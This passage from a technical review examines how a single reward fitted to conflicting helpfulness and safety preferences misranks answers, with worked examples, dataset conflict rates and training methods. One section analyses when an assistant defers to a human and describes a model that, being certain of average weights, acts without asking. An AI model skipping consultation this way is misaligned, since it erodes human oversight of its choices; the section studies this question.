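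A forced choice does put a rate of exchange into the data. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a judge with two utilities who adds them with a weight w on the first and draws a new w for every choice. The draws have mean t and vary less when a parameter s is large. For large s, the judge picks the first option with a probability of about

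Φ( (tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ₂) / (τ|δ₁ − δ₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the difference in the intended weighted sum. The denominator is the noise, and because |δ₁ − δ₂| is twice the spread, the noise is proportional to the spread.

With t = 0.5 and s = 25, most draws fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The judge picks A over B 5% of the time, A over C 50%, A over D 95% and B over C 99%. For conflicting pairs at t = 0.5, these probabilities depend only on which option leads and on Shubatt and Yang's value-dissimilarity ratio.

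A developer could estimate t from enough forced choices, but it is harder to say whether t belongs in the reward. The judge might defend t as a trade-off on reflection, or t might only be the middle of a range within which the judge picks arbitrarily. The forced choices in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney experiment were at least not pure noise.

### From a crowd to one judge

Most of the theory about fitting one reward to conflicting preferences concerns groups of people. It also applies to a single judge who attends to one objective at a time and switches between objectives at random, because that judge's labels look like those of a crowd in which each person cares about one objective. Conflict between objectives isn't a problem when the judge always uses the same weights and has Bradley–Terry noise, because the fitted reward is then exactly that judge's weighted sum.

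Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single reward fitted to a mixed group ranks answers by Borda count, which here is the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn alternative. This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer equals the observed one, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's reward.

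Suppose half of the labellers judge the fever answers by helpfulness alone and half by safety alone. Labels on all four conflicting pairs split evenly, so the rewards are the same as when the developer records ties. C ranks above A only because C beats D on both objectives. Without D, A, B and C all get the same reward. If the developer keeps D and adds two answers that score (8, 1) and (8, 1.5), which A dominates but B and C don't, A ranks first. The ranking depends on which other answers are in the data, and collecting more labels doesn't change this.

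Borda counts also don't reflect how strongly people feel. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries (a reward of 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but Borda ranks medium first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either. They found a similar pattern in a survey of 5,101 people about electric cars, where Borda ranked the third of four answers first although none of the three political groups liked it best. A moderate change in how often each answer was used as the alternative in comparisons also changed the winner.

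### When the better answer gets the lower reward

Borda counts do at least satisfy unanimity. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer also wins more often against the rest, so a reward that can take any value for each answer ranks it higher. But real reward models compute the reward from features of the text, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reward linear in those features can violate unanimity.

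Their counterexample can be restated in terms of helpfulness and safety. Suppose three answers have (helpfulness, safety) scores of (7, 4), (6, 5) and (4, 6). Two thirds of the labellers care only about helpfulness and a third only about safety, so every pair splits two to one in favour of the more helpful answer. The single reward that best fits these comparisons falls by about 0.47 from each answer to the next. Helpfulness falls by 1 and then by 2, while safety rises by 1 each time, so the only linear reward that falls by the same amount at both steps gives helpfulness no weight and subtracts about 0.47 for every point of safety.

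Now suppose each answer has a copy, and the third answer's copy is better by 0.01 on both objectives. Every labeller prefers that copy to the original, but the difference hardly affects the fit, and the copy gets the lower reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure as the result of a limited budget for the size of the weights. When labellers disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large reward difference in either direction, which limits how large the weights can be. Within that limit, comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences have more influence on the fitted weights, and a small difference has little, even when labellers agree on it unanimously. The paper treats each principle in a written set, such as "more helpful" or "less toxic", as a voter, so its results apply directly to conflicting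 objectives.

A more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem. Unanimity can provably still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Unanimity holds for linear rewards if the comparisons have equal length and cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and if some further assumptions are met. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

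The features are numbers from inside a language model, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of them stand for safety. A developer therefore can't protect safety by forbidding negative weights, as they could if the features were the helpfulness and safety scores themselves. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead allow each answer a small individual adjustment to its reward and look for the smallest total adjustment that makes the ranking respect unanimous and majority preferences. The adjustments can't help with new answers, so a second version of the method is also designed to make the linear part right on its own. On a data set with labels from individual annotators, it produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

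### How the error grows with the spread

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) contains an early impossibility result for training on a single reward. When groups of people have different preferences, the trained model must fall short of what some group wants, and the lower bound on the shortfall grows with a measure of how much the groups differ.

Shirali and colleagues derive an approximation whose relevant measure is the variance of the reward differences across people. If we replace people with objectives, this variance is the square of the spread. Suppose a randomly chosen objective decides each comparison, with Bradley–Terry noise. The table compares the chance that the first answer wins with the chance implied by its average lead.

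| Pair | δ | Spread | Implied by the average lead | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −4) | 3 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| A and C | (5, −5) | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and D | (6, −3) | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| B and C | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| B and D | (4, 1) | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| C and D | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A and C both lead D by 1.5 points on average. Judged by these win rates alone, C would lead D by 1.42 points and A by only 0.09. A larger spread makes an uneven pair look closer to even.

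Shirali and colleagues propose correcting for this by adding half the variance times the second derivative of the logistic function at the average lead. The correction gives the actual 0.81 for C and D but a probability of −0.14 for A and D, so it works only when the disagreement is small.

The correction also needs information that ordinary labels lack. Suppose an answer wins two thirds of its comparisons. If everyone prefers it with probability 2/3, its average lead is 0.69. If half the people prefer it 97% of the time and the other half 37% of the time, its average lead is 1.41. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels like these. Two labels from the same person are enough to estimate the variance. For a judge who switches between objectives, both labels would have to be made with the same objective in mind, so the developer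 would have to name the objective.

With still more information, discarding disagreements can be right. Suppose a developer asks separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer, and both judgements have Bradley–Terry noise. For B and C, the two judgements agree on B with probability 0.26 and on C with probability 0.035. The ratio is about 7.4, or e², where 2 is B's lead in total score. In general the ratio is e^(Σδ), the same odds that MOBT gives for "first better" against "second better". The developer can therefore recover the total score, including the rate of exchange between the objectives, from only the pairs on which the judgements agree.

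This differs from the earlier result, that discarding the hard pairs leaves no rate of exchange, because the judge here is noisy. If a judge never errs, its judgements on the two objectives agree only when one answer dominates. A noisy judge's judgements sometimes agree by accident on conflicting pairs, and how often they do so in each direction depends on the size of the differences. But these accidents are rare when the conflict is strong. The two judgements agree 29% of the time for B and C, 5% for A and D, and 1.3% for A and C.

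Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a class of methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferences. With more than three types of people, any loss in this class that finds the right policy from unlimited data must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem doesn't cover two or three types, so it doesn't settle the case where helpfulness and safety are the only objectives. A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type, or each objective, and averaging them, but this takes more training and storage.

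### Finer features and circular preferences

A single reward also fails when preferences form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. The best single reward gives all three answers the same value, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

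A single judge can produce exactly these numbers by picking one of three objectives at random for each comparison, if the three options score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on those objectives. With two objectives, a judge whose weights vary can't produce a circle. Each comparison depends only on whether the weight on one objective is above or below some threshold, so in each pair the option that the median weight favours wins more often.

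Excess loss is how much worse a reward predicts choices than the true probabilities do. Dong and colleagues split it into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the features fail to distinguish answers that people treat differently. The agreement cost arises when the preferences visible through the features don't fit any single reward. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing circular preferences that coarser features hid.

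In their example, coarse features make the first and third answers look alike. The best reward then has an excess loss of about 0.057 per pair, all of it embedding loss. Finer features distinguish all three answers, and the best reward's excess loss is still about 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, one of the two parts rose and the other fell as the features became finer, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Finer features can't make the best possible reward worse, because that reward could ignore the extra detail. A rise in the total must therefore come from the fitting procedure or from limits on the rewards, and it is a poor reason to remove distinctions between answers from a reward model's features.

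A single reward can also fit badly when the preferences are not circular. For the judge with t = 0.5 and s = 25, the log-odds are −3.0 for A over B, 5.1 for B over C and 0 for C over A. Under any single reward these three numbers would add up to zero, but they add up to 2.1, as much as in the circular example. The misfit is less harmful here because only the predicted probabilities are wrong. The ranking, with B first and A and C tied, is the one the judge's average weight implies.

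### The case for one weighting

A chatbot has to give some answer, and that answer implies only a little about how it trades off the objectives. Giving C instead of A is consistent with any weight on helpfulness below 1/2, and giving B when all four answers are available is consistent with any weight between 1/4 and 2/3.

Over many conversations, inconsistent trade-offs can lower a chatbot's total scores on both objectives. Suppose a chatbot gives A when the choice is between A and B, which requires a weight above 2/3, but gives C when the choice is between A and C. Its totals over the two conversations are 13 for helpfulness and 9 for safety. If it gave B in the first conversation and flipped a coin between A and C in the second, its totals would average 13.5 and 10.5, which is better on both. Using the same weight throughout avoids such losses. This doesn't show which weight is right, and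 a judge can still find A and C incomparable as long as the chatbot acts consistently.

Shirali and colleagues give a second argument, based on what comparisons can determine. Bradley–Terry labels don't change if one adds a constant to all of a person's rewards, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums do. The rule of maximising the lowest reward, which *MaxMin-RLHF* uses to protect the worst-off group, does not. With the fever scores, it picks B, whose lowest score is 6. Adding 10 to every safety score changes no comparison on safety, but the rule then picks A, whose lowest score is now 9.

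An average with equal weights is a natural compromise between different people's preferences because everyone counts the same. The argument for a sum also applies to objectives that a developer learns from separate comparisons, but the argument for equal weights doesn't, because splitting helpfulness into three objectives would triple its influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the premise that a rational agent needs one utility function for everything. They argue that developers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a task, and that reward learning suits narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale.

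### An assistant that accepts incomparable answers

An agent can ask a human instead of acting, so the argument that it must act is incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that has found a new option x to replace a human's current option o. The assistant can carry out x, leave o in place or defer to the human, who then chooses. Its payoff is the human's utility, which it has estimated from earlier choices.

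Start with a single utility function. Suppose the assistant's estimate of x's lead over o is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation q. Carrying out x gains μ on average, and leaving o gains nothing. If the human perceives the utility of each option with an error of standard deviation σ, deferring gains

μΦ(μ/k) + (q²/k)φ(μ/k), where k = √(q² + 2σ²)

and φ is the normal density. With μ = 1 and q = 2, deferring gains 1.40 if the human makes no errors, 1.06 if σ is 2 and 0.92 if σ is 3, so in the last case the assistant does better to act alone. If the assistant is certain (q = 0), deferring to a human who makes any errors is always worse than choosing the better option itself.

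Forcing a judge to choose makes the judge appear to make such errors. Suppose o is C and x is the version of A with a safety of 2.1. With equal weights that add up to 1, x leads by 0.05, and the judge with randomly varying weights picks it only 52% of the time. An assistant that is certain of the average weights treats the judge's difficulty with the trade-off as unreliability. It expects to gain 0.05 by acting and 0.026 by asking, so it acts without asking.

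Benavoli and colleagues therefore let the human say that two options are incomparable. The assistant learns several utilities instead of one and compares outcomes only by dominance. The human keeps o unless x is better. They prove that in this setting, if the human makes no errors, deferring to the human is never dominated, whether or not the assistant is certain.

This falls short of a reason to defer. If o is C and x is A, carrying out x yields (9, 2), while keeping o and deferring both yield (4, 7). No action dominates another, so an assistant that carries out A breaks no rule of the model. Benavoli and colleagues hold that the assistant takes no action in such cases, but this requires a current option to fall back on. A chatbot has no such option when a parent asks it about a fever, and silence would also have scores for helpfulness and safety.

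Allowing incomparability removes only the errors caused by forcing a choice. If the human makes other errors and the assistant is certain about what the human wants, deferring is dominated again, so the assistant still needs to be uncertain. The penalty for asking must also be small. In the version with one utility, even a small penalty for each question makes an assistant that is certain stop asking.

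Finally, the assistant would need to know why a person can't choose. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish conflict between several utilities from limited discernment, in which a person has one utility but can't detect small differences in it. Two of the fever pairs could help to tell these apart. A and C each lead D by 3 points in total, so someone with limited discernment and equal weights should find A and D as hard to compare as C and D. Someone who hesitates because of conflict should hesitate only over A and D. But this test can't rule out Shubatt and Yang's explanation, under which A and D are also the harder pair to compare.

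## How much do objectives conflict in language model training, and what helps?

How much a single reward loses depends on how often objectives conflict in real training data. Researchers can count these conflicts in several public data sets, because the labellers judged each answer on more than one objective.

### Conflict rates in public data sets

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted the conflicting pairs in two data sets, BeaverTails and HelpSteer. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did the same for 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries. The last column gives the share of conflicting pairs we would expect if the objectives were unrelated.

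| Data set | Objectives | Conflicting pairs | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 54% | 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Quality, conciseness | 60% | 50% |
| HelpSteer | Three attributes | 12% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | Four attributes | 16% | 88% |
| HelpSteer | Five attributes | 18% | 94% |

People supplied these labels, except for conciseness, where Chen and colleagues automatically labelled the shorter summary as more concise. The figure for BeaverTails corresponds to a Kendall's τ of only −0.08, so knowing which answer is more helpful barely helps predict which is less harmful. Li and colleagues nevertheless say the figure shows strong conflict. The summary labels conflict more, with a τ of −0.2, while the HelpSteer attributes mostly agree.

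HelpSteer's scores run from 0 to 4, so ties are common. Li and colleagues use a format that can only record which answer is better on each objective, and they leave out tied pairs. Leaving them out can raise or lower the conflict rate, because some of these pairs conflict on other attributes, while in others one answer dominates.

For the successor data set, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations instead of conflict rates. The formula arccos(ρ)/π converts each correlation ρ into an approximate share of conflicting pairs.

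| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Correlation, HelpSteer | Implied conflict | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Implied conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 18% | 0.94 | 11% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 28% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 42% | 0.18 | 44% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 42% | 0.06 | 48% |

These shares are rough. The formula assumes normally distributed scores without ties, but coherence in HelpSteer2 averages 3.64 out of 4, so many answers must tie near the top. The correlations also cover all answers, not just pairs of answers to the same question. The error can be large. For HelpSteer, the formula gives 42% for helpfulness and complexity alone. The share for all five attributes should be at least as high on the same pairs, but Li and colleagues counted 18%.

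About 1,000 people in the United States labelled HelpSteer2, with at least three rating each answer. Wang and colleagues dropped samples on which the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, which may have removed some answers with conflicting merits. Agreement among the remaining labellers was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so some apparent conflicts are probably noise. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), about half of people's explanations for their preferences concern correctness, half coherence and a third verbosity, but these figures don't measure how often those attributes favour different answers.

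The AI model GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset by scoring four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). In a test that allowed ties, *UltraFeedback* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

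*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) uses 35,945 UltraFeedback pairs whose honesty and helpfulness labels differ. That is about 9% of candidate pairs if all six pairs per prompt were candidates, and a larger share if fewer were. Some of these pairs may be ties on one objective rather than conflicts, because the paper records a preference for the second answer unless the first scores strictly higher. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between UltraFeedback objectives, which would imply conflict on 16% to 20% of pairs.

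Some methods hide the conflict before training starts. *MAPES* (2026) assigns each UltraFeedback pair to the value on which the chosen answer has the largest lead, then trains a separate expert model on each value's pairs. A pair whose chosen answer leads by 2 points on honesty but trails by 1 on helpfulness is treated as an ordinary example of honesty.

The PKU-SafeRLHF data set compares answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected these comparisons from 28 annotators working with AI. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) selects the data set's hardest cases by keeping only pairs that differ in the severity of harm and in which the more helpful answer isn't the safer one.

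*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds conflict in 50–60% of the pairs it selects for training from PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% of those from UltraFeedback and 58–80% of those from HelpSteer. These rates don't describe the whole data sets, because the method looks for pairs on which the model disagrees with at least one objective, as it must whenever the objectives conflict.

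### Training with more or less conflict

Li and colleagues tested how conflict affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preferences without a reward model. For a pair of answers, let z be β times the change in the log-odds of the first answer against the second since training began. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO reduces the loss −log σ(z) if the label favours the first answer and −log σ(−z) if it favours the second.

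If one objective, with weight w, favours the first answer and another, with weight 1 − w, favours the second, the weighted loss is lowest at σ(z) = w. At equal weights, z = 0, so the loss is lowest when the odds between the two answers are the same as before training. At w = 0.8, z is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the odds change by a factor of about a million. Only the slopes of the two losses are exact opposites, and only at z = 0, although Li and colleagues describe the losses themselves that way.

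Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. The objectives were correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer, and helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails. They used DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters, and MODPO, which adds one objective's learned reward to the DPO loss of the other.

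Average scores on both objectives fell as the share of conflict rose, and they fell further for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. At 90% conflict, the models from DPO soups were hardly better than the model before training. The pattern was the same for a second model, LLaMA-2-7B, on BeaverTails. Inconsistent labels probably don't explain the drop in DPO soups, because each separate model trains on consistent labels. When 90% of pairs conflict, nearly every example that makes one model more helpful also makes it less harmless, and averaging the two models cancels much of what they learned. The subsets may also differ in other ways, since questions about harmful acts probably produce more conflict.

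Reducing the number of conflicting pairs also had a drawback, because changing the weights then made less difference to the trained models. This is expected, since pairs without conflict reveal little about the exchange rate between objectives. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning* also concluded that informative conflicts help training, after comparing its method with a version that replaced conflicting pairs with the same number of others.

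To resolve such conflicts, Li and colleagues add a third answer that beats both others on every objective. For A and C, it would have to score above 9 for helpfulness and above 7 for safety, so B wouldn't qualify. The language model drafts candidates, criticises and revises them, and keeps those that score higher than both originals on its own learned rewards. The researchers then train it to prefer the new answer to each of the originals.

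On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 compared with the other methods. The new answers were much less harmful than the originals, but on average they scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the more helpful originals, so they often can't have dominated both originals. The method brought no improvement when used on pairs without conflict. It therefore reduces conflict by changing the options, and its final stage does not determine the order of A and C.

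Objectives that conflict little in the data can still be hard to balance in training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* found that training on UltraFeedback made the second objective worse at every weight, despite the high correlations between objectives. The trained models' answers also changed in length and became repetitive, which explains at least part of the decline.

Labelling each objective separately may help. Ji and colleagues compared training on separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness with training on one overall judgement. With their newest model, win rates against the untrained model were higher with separate labels, at 87.8% rather than 82.5% for helpfulness and 92.5% rather than 86.8% for harmlessness. But the version with separate labels also used a different training method, which maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, so the labels may not account for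 the whole improvement.

### Conflict between gradients

A gradient lists how fast a loss would rise if each of the model's parameters increased, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Researchers usually measure conflict between the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two objectives by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos = g₁·g₂ / (|g₁| |g₂|).

The cosine between the changes that two objectives call for is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) rescales the cosine to (1 − cos)/2, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions, and calculates it separately for each attention head, a small component of the model.

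This rescaled index equals the share of conflicting pairs in the simple case where DPO training is just starting, both objectives label the same pairs without ties, and each pair affects its own parameters by the same amount. Each pair then adds a fixed amount to g₁·g₂ if the objectives agree on it and subtracts that amount if they conflict. The cosine therefore equals Kendall's τ, which is −0.08 for BeaverTails.

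The two measures diverge once training has changed the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two answers, and two objectives that disagree about both pairs. The model has one parameter per question, the log-odds of one answer against the other. When the parameters are (0, 0), the objectives' gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with cosine −1. At (0, −0.5), the gradients are (1, −1.76) and (−1, 0.24), with cosine −0.68, although the objectives still disagree about both pairs.

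At that point the model already gives the second objective's preferred answer to the second question, so a small shift away from that answer raises the second objective's loss only slightly. Raising both parameters by the same small amount lowers both losses. The first objective's loss falls more on the second question than it rises on the first, while the second objective's loss falls more on the first question than it rises on the second. For two objectives, some step improves both unless the gradients are exactly opposite or one of them is zero.

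The gradients of two objectives can also conflict when no pair has conflicting labels. Suppose one parameter controls how readily a model refuses. Harmful requests in the safety data push it up and ordinary requests in the helpfulness data push it down, even if no pair is labelled for both objectives. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a persistently negative cosine between the gradients for a user's task and for safety when a quarter of the user's training data was harmful. Its method removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, which brings the cosine to zero and gives safety priority.

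*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model on one UltraFeedback objective after another. Both objectives improved, and their gradients were nearly perpendicular. The two gradients came from different batches of examples, and in a model with very many parameters, unrelated batches tend to give nearly perpendicular gradients regardless of the objectives. This may explain why the cosine was not clearly positive, as one might expect given how closely UltraFeedback scores correlate.

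### Correcting the direction of each step

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues published a method called RACO, which adjusts the direction of each training step when DPO losses conflict.

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each objective's DPO loss.
2. Add the gradients with the developer's weights wᵢ to get g₀.
3. Find the mixture G = Σpᵢgᵢ that makes G·g₀ + c|g₀||G| smallest, where the pᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1, and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
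4. Reduce any pᵢ that is larger than wᵢ to wᵢ.
5. Add to g₀ a vector of length c|g₀| in the direction of the reduced mixture, and move the parameters against the result.

Without the fourth step, this method is the same as an older one, CAGrad. CAGrad considers all updates within a distance c|g₀| of the weighted update and picks the one that makes the smallest improvement across the objectives as large as possible. Chen and colleagues added the fourth step because CAGrad can give too much influence to an objective that the developer considers minor.

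Their example with two questions shows the effect. The first objective has a weight of 0.05 and the second has a weight of 0.95. Lower losses are better.

| | First loss | Second loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
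| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

CAGrad gives the minor objective 69% of the mixture, and its first step improves both objectives. RACO cuts that coefficient to 0.05, and its first step no longer improves both. That step does lower the weighted loss the most, partly because the correction points in almost the same direction as g₀ and so lengthens the step. After 100 steps, however, the plain weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss.

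Chen and colleagues prove that RACO settles only at points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which is also where ordinary training on that loss stops. RACO can take a different route, and can end at a different point if there are several, but the weights still fix the exchange rate. For A and C alone, it would settle on the same odds as weighted DPO. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

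In experiments with models of four to eight billion parameters, RACO achieved better trade-offs between quality and conciseness than two methods without the correction. On Llama 3.1 8B with 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

In the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, GPT-5.1 compared the answers and was told to put harmlessness first. RACO won 47–71% of comparisons at equal weights and 53–77% with 80% of the weight on helpfulness. The percentages all fit counts out of 166. With that many comparisons, chance alone can shift a win rate by nearly 8 points in either direction, so the smaller leads are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues also tuned c separately for different models.

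### How the scale of a reward becomes its weight

Methods that do use rewards face a different problem. When they add several rewards together, the rewards that vary more have more influence on the total. One such method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the average of the group's totals and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely.

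Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward separately within the group, then adding the results. In one task, a model learns to call software tools. It receives from −3 to 3 points for the correctness of the call and 0 or 1 for the format. The table shows a possible group of four answers.

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Sum | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
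|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, right format | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Right call, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong call, right format | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong call, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Both rewards have a weight of 1, but in the summed reward correctness counts six times as much as format. In GDPO they count equally. (GDPO then rescales all advantages in a batch together, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The second and third answers now tie, although nobody decided that a correct call in the wrong format is as good as an incorrect call in the right format. How much correctness counts relative to format depends on the standard deviations in the group, so it would be different in a different group. With only two answers, safety scores of 6.00 and 6.01 produce the same advantages, ±0.71, as scores of 2 and 9.

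GDPO preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. If one of two answers earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one pass/fail reward or two, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. But conflicting rewards can still cancel out under GDPO. When three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the advantages from one reward are the negatives of those from the other, so at equal weights every total is zero, as if the answers were equally good. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but that is true only of each reward taken separately.

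GDPO still worked better in most tests. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average tool-call accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of answers in the correct format rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, another small model's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 29.4%, and the share of answers over the length limit fell from 10.8% to 6.5%. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since adopted the method.

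Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't make their weights reliable. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, because staying short is much easier than being right. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers grew from 0.2% to 12.3%. Previously, a long correct answer scored (1, 0) on correctness and length, and a short wrong one scored (0, 1), so the objectives conflicted. The developer removed this conflict by putting correctness first. The short wrong answer now scores (0, 0), so the correct answer dominates.

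### Worst cases and other averages

A developer can also replace the sum with a formula that favours balanced answers. The weighted p-mean of the scores sᵢ is

(Σwᵢsᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

The power mean of the scores is their ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches negative infinity.

| Answer | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p → 0) | p = −1 | Lowest score |
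|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 4.24 | 3.27 | 2 |
| B | 6.5 | 6.48 | 6.46 | 6 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.29 | 5.09 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 3 |

With equal weights, any p below 1 breaks the tie between A and C in favour of C, and p = −1 puts A last. The choice of p is therefore a value judgement, like the choice of weights. Vamplew and colleagues describe two related rules. One sorts the scores and gives the lowest the most weight. The other is the geometric mean, whose ranking doesn't change if someone multiplies all safety scores by 4.

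Such formulas are harder to optimise than a sum, and changing p normally requires retraining. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe projection optimization, a method from Carnegie Mellon University that breaks the problem into a series of weighted sums. They report that its regret is sublinear, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. A nearly training-free version combines models that are each already optimal for one objective.

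In the fever example, a series of weighted sums can achieve a balance between objectives that a single weighted sum cannot. Equal weights favour B, and a heavy enough weight on safety favours C. A chatbot that gives B three quarters of the time and C otherwise averages 6.25 on both objectives, which is higher than B's lower score of 6. However, each parent gets only one answer, and those who get C receive an answer that scores only 4 on one objective. If the developer takes each answer's lower score before averaging, always giving B is better. Vamplew and colleagues note that multi-objective reinforcement learning applies such formulas to the totals over a whole course of action, not to the reward at each step.

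Shapira and colleagues also describe two ways to avoid settling on one formula. The first is to let people choose from a small portfolio of models, selected so that at least one is nearly optimal for any rule within a wide range. The second is to learn many reward functions and require that, for every pair of answers, the share of functions that rank one higher matches the share of labellers who prefer it. A system could then show several answers where opinion is divided, although each function still ranks every pair.

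With equal weights, the main methods would treat A and C as follows.

| Method | Effect on conflict | Result for A and C | Can a pair stay unranked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a better answer (Li and colleagues) | Reduces it | Both rank below the new answer | Yes, in the final stage |
| Gradient surgery | Measures it, then puts safety first | C wins | No |
| Weighted DPO and RACO | Choose a compromise; only RACO takes gradient conflict into account | Odds stay as before training | No |
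| GDPO | Chooses a compromise, with weights that depend on the group | Tie, if they are the only two answers | No |
| Counting helpfulness only if safety is at least 5 | Removes it by setting a priority | C wins | No |
| p-mean with p below 1, or the worst case | Chooses a compromise | C wins | No |
| Many reward functions | Measures and preserves it | Split in the same proportion as the labels | Only across functions |
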